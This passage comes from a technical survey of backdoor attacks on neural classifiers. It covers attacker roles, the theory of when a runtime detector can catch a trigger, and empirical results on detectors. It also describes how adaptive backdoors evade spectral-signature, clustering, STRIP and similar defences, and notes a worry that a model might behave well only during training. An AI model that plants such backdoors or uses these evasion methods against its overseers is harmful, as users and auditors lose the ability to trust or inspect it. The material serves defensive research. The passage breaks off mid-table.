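The constraints also depend on what access the attacker has. Some attackers can only add poisoned examples to the training data, some run the training, and some supply finished weights, which they can edit directly. The last two roles often overlap, but a buyer can sometimes make a trainer follow an agreed procedure.

| | Only poisons data | Runs the training | Supplies finished weights |
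|---|---|---|---|
| Must commit before the defender chooses a detector? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must keep accuracy on clean data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Needs one trigger for many inputs? | Usually | Usually | No |
| Limited to trigger rules that training can learn? | Yes, if the rule enters only through labels | Not if the attacker tampers with the randomness | No |
| Can train the model against a known detector? | No | Yes | Yes |

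An attacker who can only poison the training data is the most constrained, because somebody else trains the model. The attacker can test the attack on a similar network but can't adjust the real one to make its activations look normal. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that data poisoning is the most common method in the attack literature, and that poisoning as little as 0.005% of the training data has been enough to implant a backdoor in some settings.

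Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this attacker also can't feasibly install a trigger rule that is infeasible to learn from labelled examples. The proof assumes that information about the rule, which determines which inputs count as triggered, reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the training procedure must have learned the rule from those labels. A defender with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

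Kaneko tested this on four language models that received lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger was a high value at one secret position, the attackers' models followed the rule on new lists with 0.86 to 0.94 accuracy, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 0.85 to 0.93. When the rule was a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 0.5, the level expected from guessing. The attackers' models had partly memorised their poisoned examples without learning the rule.

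The proof assumes the defender has labelled triggered inputs, which is rarely true. In one experiment, Kaneko replaced them with the results of a program that searches the backdoored model for likely triggers. This worked as well as true labels when the trigger was one or two strings of text. With three to eight strings it needed more examples, and with ten it mostly failed.

An attacker who runs the training can add a penalty whenever triggered inputs look different from clean ones. Tan and Shokri (2019) did this in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. An attacker crafting an adversarial example cannot shape the model this way because it is already trained. In this respect, trigger detectors may fare worse than the history of adversarial-example detectors suggests.

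Making the trainer use agreed code and data only partly solves the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that, for a simple type of network with randomly generated features, a trainer can plant a backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from an honestly trained one, even with access to the weights and training data.

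An attacker who supplies the finished weights has the most freedom. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in practical image classifiers and proved that, under a standard hardness assumption, no efficient inspection of the weights can separate a backdoored model from a clean reference version. The trigger worked at least 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, but accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, so even this attacker faced a tradeoff. The proof doesn't cover a runtime detector, which can examine the triggered input as well as the weights.

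A supplier can also build a backdoor without a shared trigger. In another construction in the 2022 paper, the backdoor activates when one part of the input is a valid digital signature of another part. Each triggered input can then carry a different signature. Only someone with the secret key can make these signatures, so the backdoor can be infeasible to find by querying the model. But checking a signature requires only a public key, and the basic construction isn't designed to hide this check from someone who can read the weights. A defender who found the check could run it on every input and recognise the triggered ones.

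### A game with a randomly chosen trigger

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats runtime detection as a mathematical game. The attacker may change the model to any function in a given class $\mathcal{F}$, and the defender can read the whole model. Each function takes $n$ bits as input and outputs 0 or 1.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
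2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. The attacker sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either $f$ with a new random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$. The defender must accept the first pair and reject the second.

The backdoored function has to satisfy

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[f^*(x) \neq f(x)\right] \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{but} \quad f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*).$$

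The backdoored function $f^*$ differs from the original function $f$ on the trigger and almost nowhere else. The defender receives one of the two functions and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$ labelled by that function, but never sees both $f$ and $f^*$. The class $\mathcal{F}$ is *$\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$* if some detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

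Some of these rules make defence harder. The attacker knows the detection method, so a guarantee in this game doesn't depend on keeping the detector secret. The trigger is an ordinary draw from $\mathcal{D}$, so a test based only on the input is useless. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) notes that letting the attacker choose the distribution also makes defence harder. The rules help the defender, however, by giving the attacker no influence on the trigger.

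For example, take the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs, all equally likely, and let $\mathcal{F}$ contain the functions that output 1 on exactly one input. The attacker commits to one of them as $f$. A trigger is then drawn at random, and $f$ almost certainly outputs 0 on it. So the attacker's $f^*$ has to be the only function in $\mathcal{F}$ that outputs 1 on the trigger. A defender who rejects whenever the output is 1 wins 1,023 times out of 1,024.

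If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing $f$, it can choose an original function that outputs 1 only on the trigger and a backdoored version that outputs 1 only on some other random input. This in effect removes a backdoor instead of inserting one. Whether the defender receives the original or the backdoored version, it sees a function that outputs 1 on one random input, together with another input on which the function almost always outputs 0. The defender cannot tell the two cases apart, so it can only guess.

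### Retraining and voting

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of $\mathcal{F}$, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "output 1 if the number exceeds a threshold" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single number either label, but given two numbers, they can't output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the VC dimension of neural networks is similar to their number of parameters.

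Writing $d$ for the VC dimension, Christiano and colleagues proved that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. Detection becomes reliable only if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$. Their proof shows that the defender can win with probability at least $1 - 15d\varepsilon$, and that the attacker can hold any defender to $1 - \frac{1}{2}(d-1)\varepsilon$ or to one half, whichever is larger. With $d = 1{,}000$ and an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a thousand, nobody can do noticeably better than guessing.

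In the winning method, the defender tries to predict what the original function would output on the input in question. The defender draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, labels them with the suspect function and trains a new predictor on them. The sample is small enough that it probably contains no input on which the original and suspect functions disagree, so the predictor usually learns only the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictors on the input in question and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

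This step needs a random trigger because a learning algorithm's error rate is an average over $\mathcal{D}$, and its predictions may still be wrong on particular inputs. Since $x^*$ is drawn from $\mathcal{D}$ independently of those mistakes, the average applies to the trigger as well. An attacker who could choose $x^*$ could look for an input that the new predictors get wrong.

The limit on the defender comes from a set of $d$ inputs that functions in $\mathcal{F}$ can label in every possible way. The labels of the other inputs in this set give no information about the trigger's label, so an attacker can flip that label without leaving evidence.

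For real networks, the requirement on $\varepsilon$ is strict. Gu and colleagues' backdoored sign classifier was 0.7 percentage points less accurate on ordinary images than the clean network. If the clean network counts as $f$, the two networks disagree on at least about 0.7% of images, and the lower bound of $1 - 15d\varepsilon$ is no better than guessing once the VC dimension reaches 5. Real networks have thousands to billions of parameters. A buyer can't check the requirement either, because a test on 10,000 images can't tell an $\varepsilon$ of one in a million from zero. ARC replies that learning works much better in practice than VC bounds suggest, and that a defence based on learning would benefit too.

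### Defenders with limited time

The predictor in this proof runs in exponential time. To model a more realistic defender, Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method can reach any desired confidence once $\varepsilon$ is below some polynomially small bound.

They compare this with efficient PAC (probably approximately correct) learnability. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution, and produce a hypothesis that is very likely to be approximately correct. Every such class is also efficiently defendable, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to train the predictors that vote.

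The converse fails, because some classes of functions are efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable. In a suitably sized collection of random functions, any two functions disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the defender can accept everything. Yet these functions cannot be learned efficiently. This example is artificial, and Christiano and colleagues had no natural one.

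The main negative result is that polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks, are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. In the proof, the original circuit's outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, and the backdoored circuit flips the output only on the trigger. The defender can't predict the correct output for the trigger, and the obfuscation hides the fact that this output was changed. Any polynomial-time defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even though the trigger is chosen at random.

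Of the three attackers, this result mainly helps the one who supplies the weights. Kaneko points out that a poisoner who only changes labels doesn't choose the function directly, so the obstacle doesn't arise. Choudhary and colleagues note that indistinguishability obfuscation remains impractical, so the threat is still theoretical even when the attacker supplies the weights.

### Decision trees

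Decision trees are an example where defence can be faster than learning. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, and the results determine which leaf the input reaches and therefore the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a leaf reached by testing $k$ different bits receives a fraction $2^{-k}$ of them. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender only needs to check the depth of the leaf that an input reaches.

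Suppose a tree has at most 100 leaves and the defender wants to be wrong at most 1% of the time. The defender rejects any input whose leaf receives at most 0.01% of inputs, which means a leaf at depth 14 or more. Since there are at most 100 such leaves, together they receive at most 1% of ordinary inputs. The trigger is itself a random input, so it very probably reached a common leaf in the original tree. If it also reached a common leaf in the backdoored tree, the inputs that reach both leaves would make up more than $0.01\% \times 0.01\%$ of all inputs, or one in 100 million. The trees disagree on all of these inputs, so if the attacker is restricted to an $\varepsilon$ below that, the trigger must reach a deep leaf, where the defender rejects it.

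This check takes about as long as running the tree once and needs no other inputs. By contrast, nobody knows whether polynomial-size trees can be learned efficiently from random examples under the same conditions. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence "mechanistic" because it examines how the model reached its output. The defence is a small, provable case of what ARC hoped mechanistic anomaly detection could do.

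The idea doesn't extend easily to other models. For formulas built from AND and OR gates, a defender might look for gates that receive a rare combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats this check. It differs from the original on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time on random data. Writing the formula in an equivalent form makes the backdoor obvious, so a defender might have to rewrite the formula first.

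### When attackers choose their triggers

Real attackers choose a convenient trigger, such as a Post-it note, rather than a random one. ARC concedes that letting the attacker choose the trigger would in general make defence impossible in the game, since the attacker could find two functions that agree on most inputs and use an input on which they disagree. The positive theorems therefore give no guarantee against a real attacker. The negative result for circuits still applies, because an attacker who may choose the trigger can also choose it at random.

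The retraining method may still work against many chosen triggers. It misses a trigger only if most of the retrained models also give the attacker's answer. Models trained on samples without yellow squares would probably still classify the marked stop sign correctly, no matter who chose the square. To evade this detector, the attacker would need a trigger that also fools models that never learned the backdoor, which amounts to an adversarial example that works across models. An adversarial perturbation served as a trigger in *BeniFul*, which suggests that such triggers are possible.

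ARC worries most about a model that behaves well only during training. No person picks the trigger in that case, but it isn't random either, because it depends on the model's reasoning about its situation. Retraining might reproduce the same behaviour. ARC suggests studying other restrictions on the attacker, such as limited computing power or a requirement that the defender can see how the attacker produced the model.

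*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) lets the attacker choose both the model and the input, but assumes that the data come from nature and that the true labels follow a simple pattern. If the labels are close to a linear function, the defender can estimate the correct label of a suspicious input without using the model's answer on it. The defender queries the model at two random points on a line through the input, extrapolates to the input, repeats this several times and takes the median. Each queried point, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the attacker can't have corrupted many of them without ruining the model's accuracy. Adding noise to the input lacks this protection, because the attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all nearby inputs.

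The method gives a safe answer whether or not the input carries a trigger, without having to detect one. Its basic version magnifies the model's ordinary errors in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Similar methods work for polynomials and for some functions of bits, including shallow decision trees, but no method of this kind works for every data distribution. Nobody has shown that traffic sign labels follow any of these patterns.

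## Do detectors built for one kind of input catch another?

Researchers can test directly whether a detector built for adversarial examples also flags inputs containing backdoor triggers. Jin and colleagues did this with four detectors in 2020 and later expanded the study into a journal article, *Can We Mitigate Backdoor Attack Using Adversarial Detection Methods?* (2022). The article adds three attacks, and its main results are the same as in the 2020 version.

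### Four detectors, four backdoors

The backdoors were in the style of Gu and colleagues' yellow square. For handwritten digits (MNIST), Jin and colleagues put a white square of 4 by 4 pixels in the corner of 6,000 of the 60,000 training images and labelled them all "1". For a classifier of 43 types of German traffic sign (GTSRB), the trigger was a similar white square. For two classifiers of celebrity faces (PubFig), the triggers were a coloured square and a watermark across the whole picture. Every trigger worked at least 97% of the time, and the backdoors reduced accuracy on clean images by at most 1.3 percentage points. The adversarial examples all came from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for small changes.

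Two of the detectors were kernel density and local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which compare an input's activations with those of clean inputs. The third, model mutation, comes from *Adversarial Sample Detection for Deep Neural Network through Model Mutation Testing* (2018). It adds random noise to the network's weights to make many slightly different copies, or mutants, and counts how often the input's label changes among them.

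The fourth follows the label through the network, much as NIC does. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (2018) introduced it. At each layer, a simple classifier guesses the label from the nearest clean examples in that layer's feature space. Clean inputs show how often the guess normally changes between one layer and the next. If $p_i$ is that rate at layer $i$, the score of a new input is

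$$LL(x) = \sum_i \begin{cases} \log p_i & \text{if the guess changes at layer } i \\ \log(1-p_i) & \text{if it stays the same,} \end{cases}$$

and a low score is suspicious. Suppose the normal rates are 30%, 10% and 2% at three successive layers. An input whose label never changes scores $\ln(0.7 \times 0.9 \times 0.98) = -0.5$. One that changes only at the first of these layers scores $-1.3$, and one that changes only at the last scores $-4.4$. Late changes count most because clean inputs have usually settled on a label by then.

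The AUROC scores were as follows, with adversarial examples first in each pair and triggered inputs second:

| Detector | Digits | Traffic signs | Faces, coloured square | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | 0.976 / 0.927 | 0.939 / 0.818 | 0.925 / 0.965 | 0.849 / 0.808 |
| Label switching | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.850 / 0.963 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.945 / 0.957 |
| Kernel density | 0.855 / 0.9999 | 0.795 / 0.993 | 0.808 / 0.996 | 0.780 / 0.709 |
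| LID | 0.925 / 0.967 | 0.907 / 0.993 | 0.829 / 0.877 | 0.851 / 0.759 |

In ten of the sixteen pairs, the detector did better on triggered inputs than on the adversarial examples it was designed for. Kernel density improved most. It was mediocre at detecting adversarial examples on all four models but nearly perfect at detecting the three square triggers.

The likely reason is that triggered digits produce quite different activations from clean "1"s, even though the network classifies them as "1". When Jin and colleagues plotted the last layer's activations for the digit classifier, the triggered images formed a separate cluster. The density score compares each input with clean members of its predicted class, so it flags the whole cluster. This is a clear example of latent separability, which these backdoors were not designed to avoid.

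The watermark was harder to detect. Its density scores overlapped heavily with those of clean faces, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the trigger being spread over the whole image. Label switching still reached 0.957 on the watermark and at least 0.949 on every trigger, because early layers matched the watermarked faces to the original person and later layers matched them to the attacker's target. Adversarial examples showed the same shift. This similarity helps a detector meant to catch both attacks, although Jin and colleagues found the two very hard to tell apart this way.

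### Why model mutation had to run twice

Model mutation is the exception among the four, because it transferred only after Jin and colleagues had turned it around.

In its original form, the detector relies on adversarial examples lying so close to the decision boundary that small changes to the weights often change their labels. To decide how many changes are too many, the detector uses a sequential probability ratio test. With $z$ changed labels among $n$ mutants, it computes

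$$R = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{z}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-z},$$

where $p_0$ is a rate of label changes slightly above the chosen threshold and $p_1$ a rate slightly below it. Take 15% and 5% as an illustration. If 5 of 20 mutants change the label, $R$ is about 0.02, so this result is some 46 times likelier at the higher rate, and the detector flags the input. If none of the 20 changes it, the result is about 9 times likelier at the lower rate.

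A triggered input passes this test because its label survives small changes to the weights at least as well as a clean input's does, so no threshold on the number of label changes can identify it. Jin and colleagues therefore added a second stage with the opposite rule. This stage adds much more noise to the weights, enough to change the labels of most clean inputs, and treats an input as triggered if its label stays the same and clean if it changes often. For the same reason, the noise example with three distances from the boundary needed two noise settings with opposite rules.

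An input that passes the first stage goes on to the second, so a clean input has two chances to cause a false alarm. If each stage had a false-positive rate of 5% and the errors were independent, the pair would flag nearly 10% of clean inputs. The AUROC scores describe each stage alone and don't reflect this combined rate. The detector is also slow, taking 230 milliseconds per digit with 100 mutants, compared with 1.5 milliseconds for the classification itself and 2.7 for the density check.

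Even with the rule reversed, model mutation did worse on triggered inputs than on adversarial examples for three of the four models. Jin and colleagues explain that some triggered inputs lay near the boundary and changed labels under heavy noise, as clean inputs did. Triggered inputs therefore lie far from the boundary on average, but there are enough exceptions to limit a detector that depends on that distance.

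Jin and colleagues tried the same reversal with random neurons switched off instead of noisy weights, adapting Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty test. This worked on the traffic-sign and face models but couldn't separate triggered digits from clean ones. They suggest that the backdoor in the very small digit network depended on only a few neurons, so switching off neurons at random disrupted the trigger too.

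### Tests that disturb the input

Two more detectors of adversarial examples failed to catch triggers. Feature squeezing failed because the median filter leaves a white-square trigger almost unchanged, so the model stays as confident in the attacker's label as before and the detector accepts the input.

Region-based classification samples many random points in a small region around the input and uses the label that the model gives most often. An adversarial example tends to lie in a thin region that the model misclassifies, so most points around it still get the correct label. But most points around a triggered input contain a working trigger, so the most common label is the one the attacker chose.

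Jin and colleagues conclude that tests based on transforming the input generally fail on triggers. That is right for the tests as designed, but the underlying measurement may well carry over if the decision rule is reversed. They reversed the rule for model mutation but not for feature squeezing. A detector that disturbed the image more strongly and flagged inputs whose labels did not change would be close to STRIP, which catches many patch triggers. Still, a defender who installs feature squeezing against adversarial examples gets no protection against a white-square trigger.

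### How far the transfer results reach

Using Carlini and Wagner's attack favours model mutation, because the attack minimises the change to the input and so leaves its examples close to the decision boundary. An attack that keeps going after the label has changed could produce adversarial examples as stable as triggered inputs. The small-noise stage would then miss them, and the large-noise stage might flag them for the wrong reason. The LID scores should be read with the same caution, since Athalye and colleagues evaded LID with high-confidence adversarial examples.

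In the longer version, Jin and colleagues added a universal adversarial perturbation and two less conspicuous backdoors. One of these generates a different trigger for each input, and the other keeps the trigger hidden in the poisoned training data. LID did best, with an AUROC of at least 0.87 in all nine combinations of attack and dataset. The others were less dependable:

- Kernel density reached only 0.66 on the universal perturbation for traffic signs, although it scored 0.99 on both of the new backdoors there.
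- Model mutation fell to 0.66 on faces when each face had its own trigger.
- Label switching fell to 0.75 on digits with the hidden trigger.

One of the new face models was only 35.6% accurate on clean faces, compared with 95.6% for the clean model. Any buyer who tested it would have rejected it, so its results are weak evidence about realistic attacks.

Like a trigger, the universal perturbation is a single pattern applied to many inputs, but it involves no tampering with the model. LID flagged it as reliably as it flagged the backdoors, so what LID measures here apparently doesn't depend on the network having been altered.

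Both versions have other limits. Jin and colleagues chose the amount of noise, the bandwidth of the density score and the number of neighbours by trying different values. A defender with no triggered inputs can't tune the trigger stage this way, though the best setting for the large noise was the same on all three datasets, so it might carry over to a new one. Jin and colleagues also assumed access to the model's weights and activations and to 1,000 clean inputs, and they tested no out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. No attacker in the study tried to evade the detectors, which they left for future work, so these are all zero-knowledge results in the terms Carlini and Wagner used in 2017.

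### Planting a backdoor to catch adversarial examples

Researchers have also tried the reverse, using a method for recognising triggers to catch adversarial examples. In *Gotta Catch 'Em All*, Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) reasoned that an attacker searching for a small change will take the easiest route to the wrong label, so they planted an easy route that their detector would recognise. Bryniarski and colleagues broke this honeypot detector in 2021.

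The route is a backdoor, which Shan and colleagues call a trapdoor. For each label $y_t$ they chose a pattern $\Delta$ of five small squares, blended faintly into the image, and trained the model to minimise

$$\ell(y, F(x)) + \lambda\, \ell(y_t, F(x+\Delta)).$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the second rewards the answer $y_t$ whenever the pattern is present. The detector compares each input's activations with the pattern's average activations, called its signature. It uses the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction.

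Against six standard attacks on four datasets, the detector caught at least 94% of adversarial examples at a false-positive rate of 5%. This held even for a face-recognition model with 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most about one percentage point. Adversarial examples with very high confidence, which LID had failed to detect, were among the easiest to catch.

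In a control experiment on a traffic-sign model without trapdoors, the same similarity measure did not separate adversarial examples from clean images. The adversarial examples' resemblance to triggered inputs therefore came from the planted backdoor. Ordinary attacks produce this resemblance when the model contains a convenient shortcut.

Shan and colleagues also proved that an input whose activations resemble those of the trapdoor will very probably get the trapdoor's label. But the defence depends on the converse, that an input which wrongly gets this label will have activations resembling the trapdoor's. They acknowledged that they had not proved this, and relied on experiments.

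The converse was false. *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks* (Carlini, 2020) reduced the basic version's AUROC to 0.02 without exceeding the original distortion limit. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught none of the adversarial examples, which resembled the trapdoor less than clean images did. Keeping the signature secret didn't prevent the attack, because ordinary attacks that fall into the trapdoor also reveal the approximate signature. Carlini recorded his work, which took two and a half hours from opening the code to the final result. His first attempt used the same formulation that Shan and colleagues had tried without success, and he could not explain why it worked for him.

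Carlini had contacted Shan and colleagues before the final version of their paper was published, and they included his attacks in it. On images of digits, one attack succeeded nearly 90% of the time against the basic defence. When the detector compared only a random 5% of the neurons, a selection the defender could change at will, the attack's success rate fell to about 40%. Shan and colleagues presented this as a preliminary sign that the defence could be repaired.

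The following year, Bryniarski and colleagues defeated a version that already included this repair, the random choice of neurons. The detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against a simple one-step attack, but their own attack succeeded 93% of the time even when they let the detector reject half of all clean images.

So a detector that recognises triggered inputs will catch adversarial examples if the defender planted the trigger and the attacker doesn't know about it. This shows how attack algorithms tend to behave, but it doesn't identify a property that adversarial examples must share with triggered inputs. Carlini's result is strong evidence that there was no such property in the activations this detector compared.

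### Using OOD images to find a backdoored model

Neither of these studies includes OOD inputs. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a method that uses OOD inputs and combines ideas from all three fields. TRODO inspects a model before deployment and decides whether it has a backdoor.

TRODO starts from Hendrycks and Gimpel's confidence score, written here as $c_f(x)$ for a classifier $f$ and an image $x$. It then borrows the method for making adversarial examples and nudges each OOD image $x_i$, within a fixed limit, towards an image $x_i^*$ about which the classifier is more confident. The result for the model is the average rise in confidence:

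$$S(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[c_f(x_i^*) - c_f(x_i)\right].$$

This nudge makes every classifier more confident, but Mirzaei and colleagues expect it to do so more readily in a backdoored one. They argue that training on a trigger leaves "blind spots", regions where the model is highly confident although they contain no clean training images. The nudge should find these regions even when the trigger is unknown. They judge whether a rise in confidence is suspicious by comparing it with the rise in a classifier known to be clean.

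On a collection of models, half of which had backdoors, TRODO classified 90.7% correctly when it could make its OOD images by distorting a few clean training images. With no training data, it distorted images from another dataset instead and classified 79.4% correctly. Both figures are for backdoors with a single target label. On round 11 of TrojAI, a public benchmark run by a US intelligence research agency, its accuracy was 61.3%, compared with about 50% for guessing. That was the lowest of its results on the six image-classification rounds that Mirzaei and colleagues tried. Accuracy also depended on the choice of OOD images. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it ranged from 79% with pictures of clothing to 97% with a collection of similar photographs.

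Mirzaei and colleagues also trained backdoored models to hide the signal. The more effective of their two attempts lowered the detector's accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9% on backdoors that send each class to a different wrong label. This is a moderate loss, but the evidence comes from the designers' own tests. The researchers also proved that, in two simple kinds of network, sensitivity to adversarial changes grows at least in proportion to the size of the trigger and the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. The proof therefore guarantees only a very small effect when an attacker poisons a tiny share of the data.

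TRODO scans models, so it can't determine whether a particular input, such as a stop sign in front of a camera, carries a trigger. Its result could still help a runtime detector, since an alarm is more likely to be correct on a model that has failed the scan than on one that has passed. In a preliminary experiment, Mirzaei and colleagues added the real triggers to OOD images, and backdoored models became much more confident about them, even when the images were very unlike the training data. An OOD detector that treats low confidence as suspicious would rate such an image as more normal with the trigger than without it, so OOD detectors that rely on confidence seem poorly suited to catching triggered inputs.

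### A test with the right controls

Scores designed for adversarial examples that measure distance or track labels inside the network often detect published backdoor triggers too, using the same decision rule. Tests that transform the input detect triggers only if the decision rule is reversed. It is unclear why the internal scores transfer. They might detect the backdoor's activity, or they might react to any image with an odd patch.

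Comparing each backdoored model with a model trained the same way but without the backdoor would distinguish between these explanations. The yellow square is a trigger only for the backdoored network. If a density score flags marked stop signs in both networks, it is responding to the square's appearance and will also flag harmless stickers. If it flags them only in the backdoored network, it is responding to how that network processes them. Shan and colleagues ran a similar control for adversarial examples, but Jin and colleagues compared triggered inputs only with clean inputs and adversarial examples.

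The same experiment should include harmless OOD images, such as snowy signs and the photograph of a cow, and adversarial examples from attacks that go well past the boundary. The experimenter would set one threshold using clean inputs, at a false-positive rate of perhaps 1%, and report the share of each group that the detector flags. AUROC can't replace this, because it summarises performance over all thresholds, while a deployed detector uses only one. A detector that flags most triggered inputs and few snowy signs would be useful on a real car. Another might have the same AUROC against clean images but flag snowy signs as often as triggered inputs, and drivers would probably switch it off because of the false alarms in winter.

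## How trigger detectors fare against attackers who know them

Jin and colleagues tested detectors on backdoors that were not designed to evade them. Other researchers have built backdoors to defeat a particular detector or the assumption it depends on. These backdoors have evaded tests that look for separate groups in feature space and a test that looks for unusually stable behaviour, and they have weakened a newer test that follows an input from layer to layer. But most attacks designed against a specific defence targeted tools for cleaning training data, and far fewer targeted runtime detectors.

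### Latent separability

Tan and Shokri trained classifiers with a penalty for differences between the activations of triggered and clean inputs, then tested them against two filters that look for such differences in training data. "Spectral signatures" finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most and removes the images that stand out along it. "Activation clustering" splits each class into two groups and removes the one that looks poisoned. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining images.

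The trigger was a white square in 5% of the training images. Spectral signatures removed almost every poisoned image when the backdoor was an ordinary one, but not when the attacker had used the penalty:

| Network and data | Poisoned images removed: ordinary backdoor | Poisoned images removed: adapted backdoor | Trigger success after retraining: ordinary | Trigger success after retraining: adapted |
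|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 37% | 1.1% | 97.3% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 98% | 53% | 1.5% | 97.3% |
| DenseNet, traffic signs | 99% | 32% | 0.0% | 89.9% |
| VGG, traffic signs | 99% | 46% | 0.3% | 90.3% |

These removal rates are about what chance would give on CIFAR-10 and much worse than chance on the traffic signs. The filter removes one and a half times as many images as the attacker poisoned. On CIFAR-10 that was 46.5% of the attacker's target class, so removing the same number of images from that class at random would have caught 46.5% of the poisoned ones. On the traffic signs, random removal would have caught 69%.

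Activation clustering failed too. On a scale where 1 means a perfect split between poisoned and clean images and 0 means a random one, it scored above 0.97 on the ordinary backdoors and between 0.0006 and 0.64 on the adapted ones. The trigger still worked on the retrained models 74% to 96% of the time. A third defence, which prunes the neurons that respond most to the trigger, could remove one adapted backdoor only by lowering the network's accuracy to 20%. This result is weaker evidence, because pruning also failed on two of the four ordinary backdoors.

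An attacker who can only poison data can't add a penalty to somebody else's training. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether this attacker's poisoned images must separate from clean ones in the network's latent space. They first confirmed that the two form distinct clusters under a wide range of published attacks, and offered two explanations. The network may learn a signal for the trigger strong enough to overwhelm everything else in the image, or it may learn a separate shortcut for the poisoned images, unrelated to the features it uses for its main task. On either explanation, the separation comes from how attackers usually poison data, and a backdoor could work without separation.

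Qi and colleagues built two attacks on this basis, using only poisoned data. Adap-Blend uses a faint picture spread over the whole image, and Adap-Patch uses several small patches. Both got past filters that assume latent separability. These filters include the two that Tan and Shokri had tested, as well as SCAn, whose developers had reported nearly perfect detection, and SPECTRE, the 2021 method by Hayase and colleagues that uses the quantum entropy score.

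Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) later tested SCAn against both attacks in *TED-LaST*. The precision and F1 scores they reported imply that SCAn caught about 80% of CIFAR-10 inputs with a plain square trigger but none with the trigger from either attack. On traffic signs, it caught 70% with the square trigger, 1% under Adap-Blend and 36% under Adap-Patch.

Runtime detectors based on feature space may still work. In Qi and colleagues' attacks, the trigger in the training images is weaker than the one the attacker uses later, so a runtime detector has a clearer signal than a filter does. Kernel density and the Mahalanobis score rely on the same assumption as the filters, but neither study tested these two methods. Attackers have also evaded language-model detectors that use internal activations.

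### Stability under disturbance

STRIP, SCALE-UP and TeCo disturb the image and treat an input as triggered if it keeps its label or loses it in an uneven pattern. Mo and colleagues tested STRIP and TeCo on the same attacks. The table gives the share of triggered inputs each caught, again calculated from precision and F1. False-positive rates were between 5% and 8%.

| Backdoor | STRIP | TeCo |
|---|---|---|
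| CIFAR-10, plain square | 99% | 18% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Blend | 4% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10, Adap-Patch | 1% | 1% |
| Traffic signs, plain square | 83% | 42% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Blend | 7% | 1% |
| Traffic signs, Adap-Patch | 4% | 5% |

STRIP did no better than chance on the new attacks. Under Adap-Patch on CIFAR-10, it flagged 1% of triggered images and 5% of clean ones. TeCo's results are harder to interpret because it already did poorly on the plain square trigger, and it did better against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10.

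These rows differ in their triggers as well as in how the attacker poisoned the data. In a cleaner comparison, Mo and colleagues kept the square trigger and changed only how they poisoned the data, so that the trigger no longer always determined the label during training. STRIP's catch rate fell from 99% to 4% on CIFAR-10 and from 83% to 13% on traffic signs. The trigger still worked every time. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell from 86% to 80%, but accuracy on clean traffic signs rose slightly.

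This would be strong evidence against STRIP if another study had not found nearly the opposite. Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TED++*, ran STRIP and SCALE-UP on Qi and colleagues' attacks with these AUROC scores:

| Backdoor | STRIP | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|
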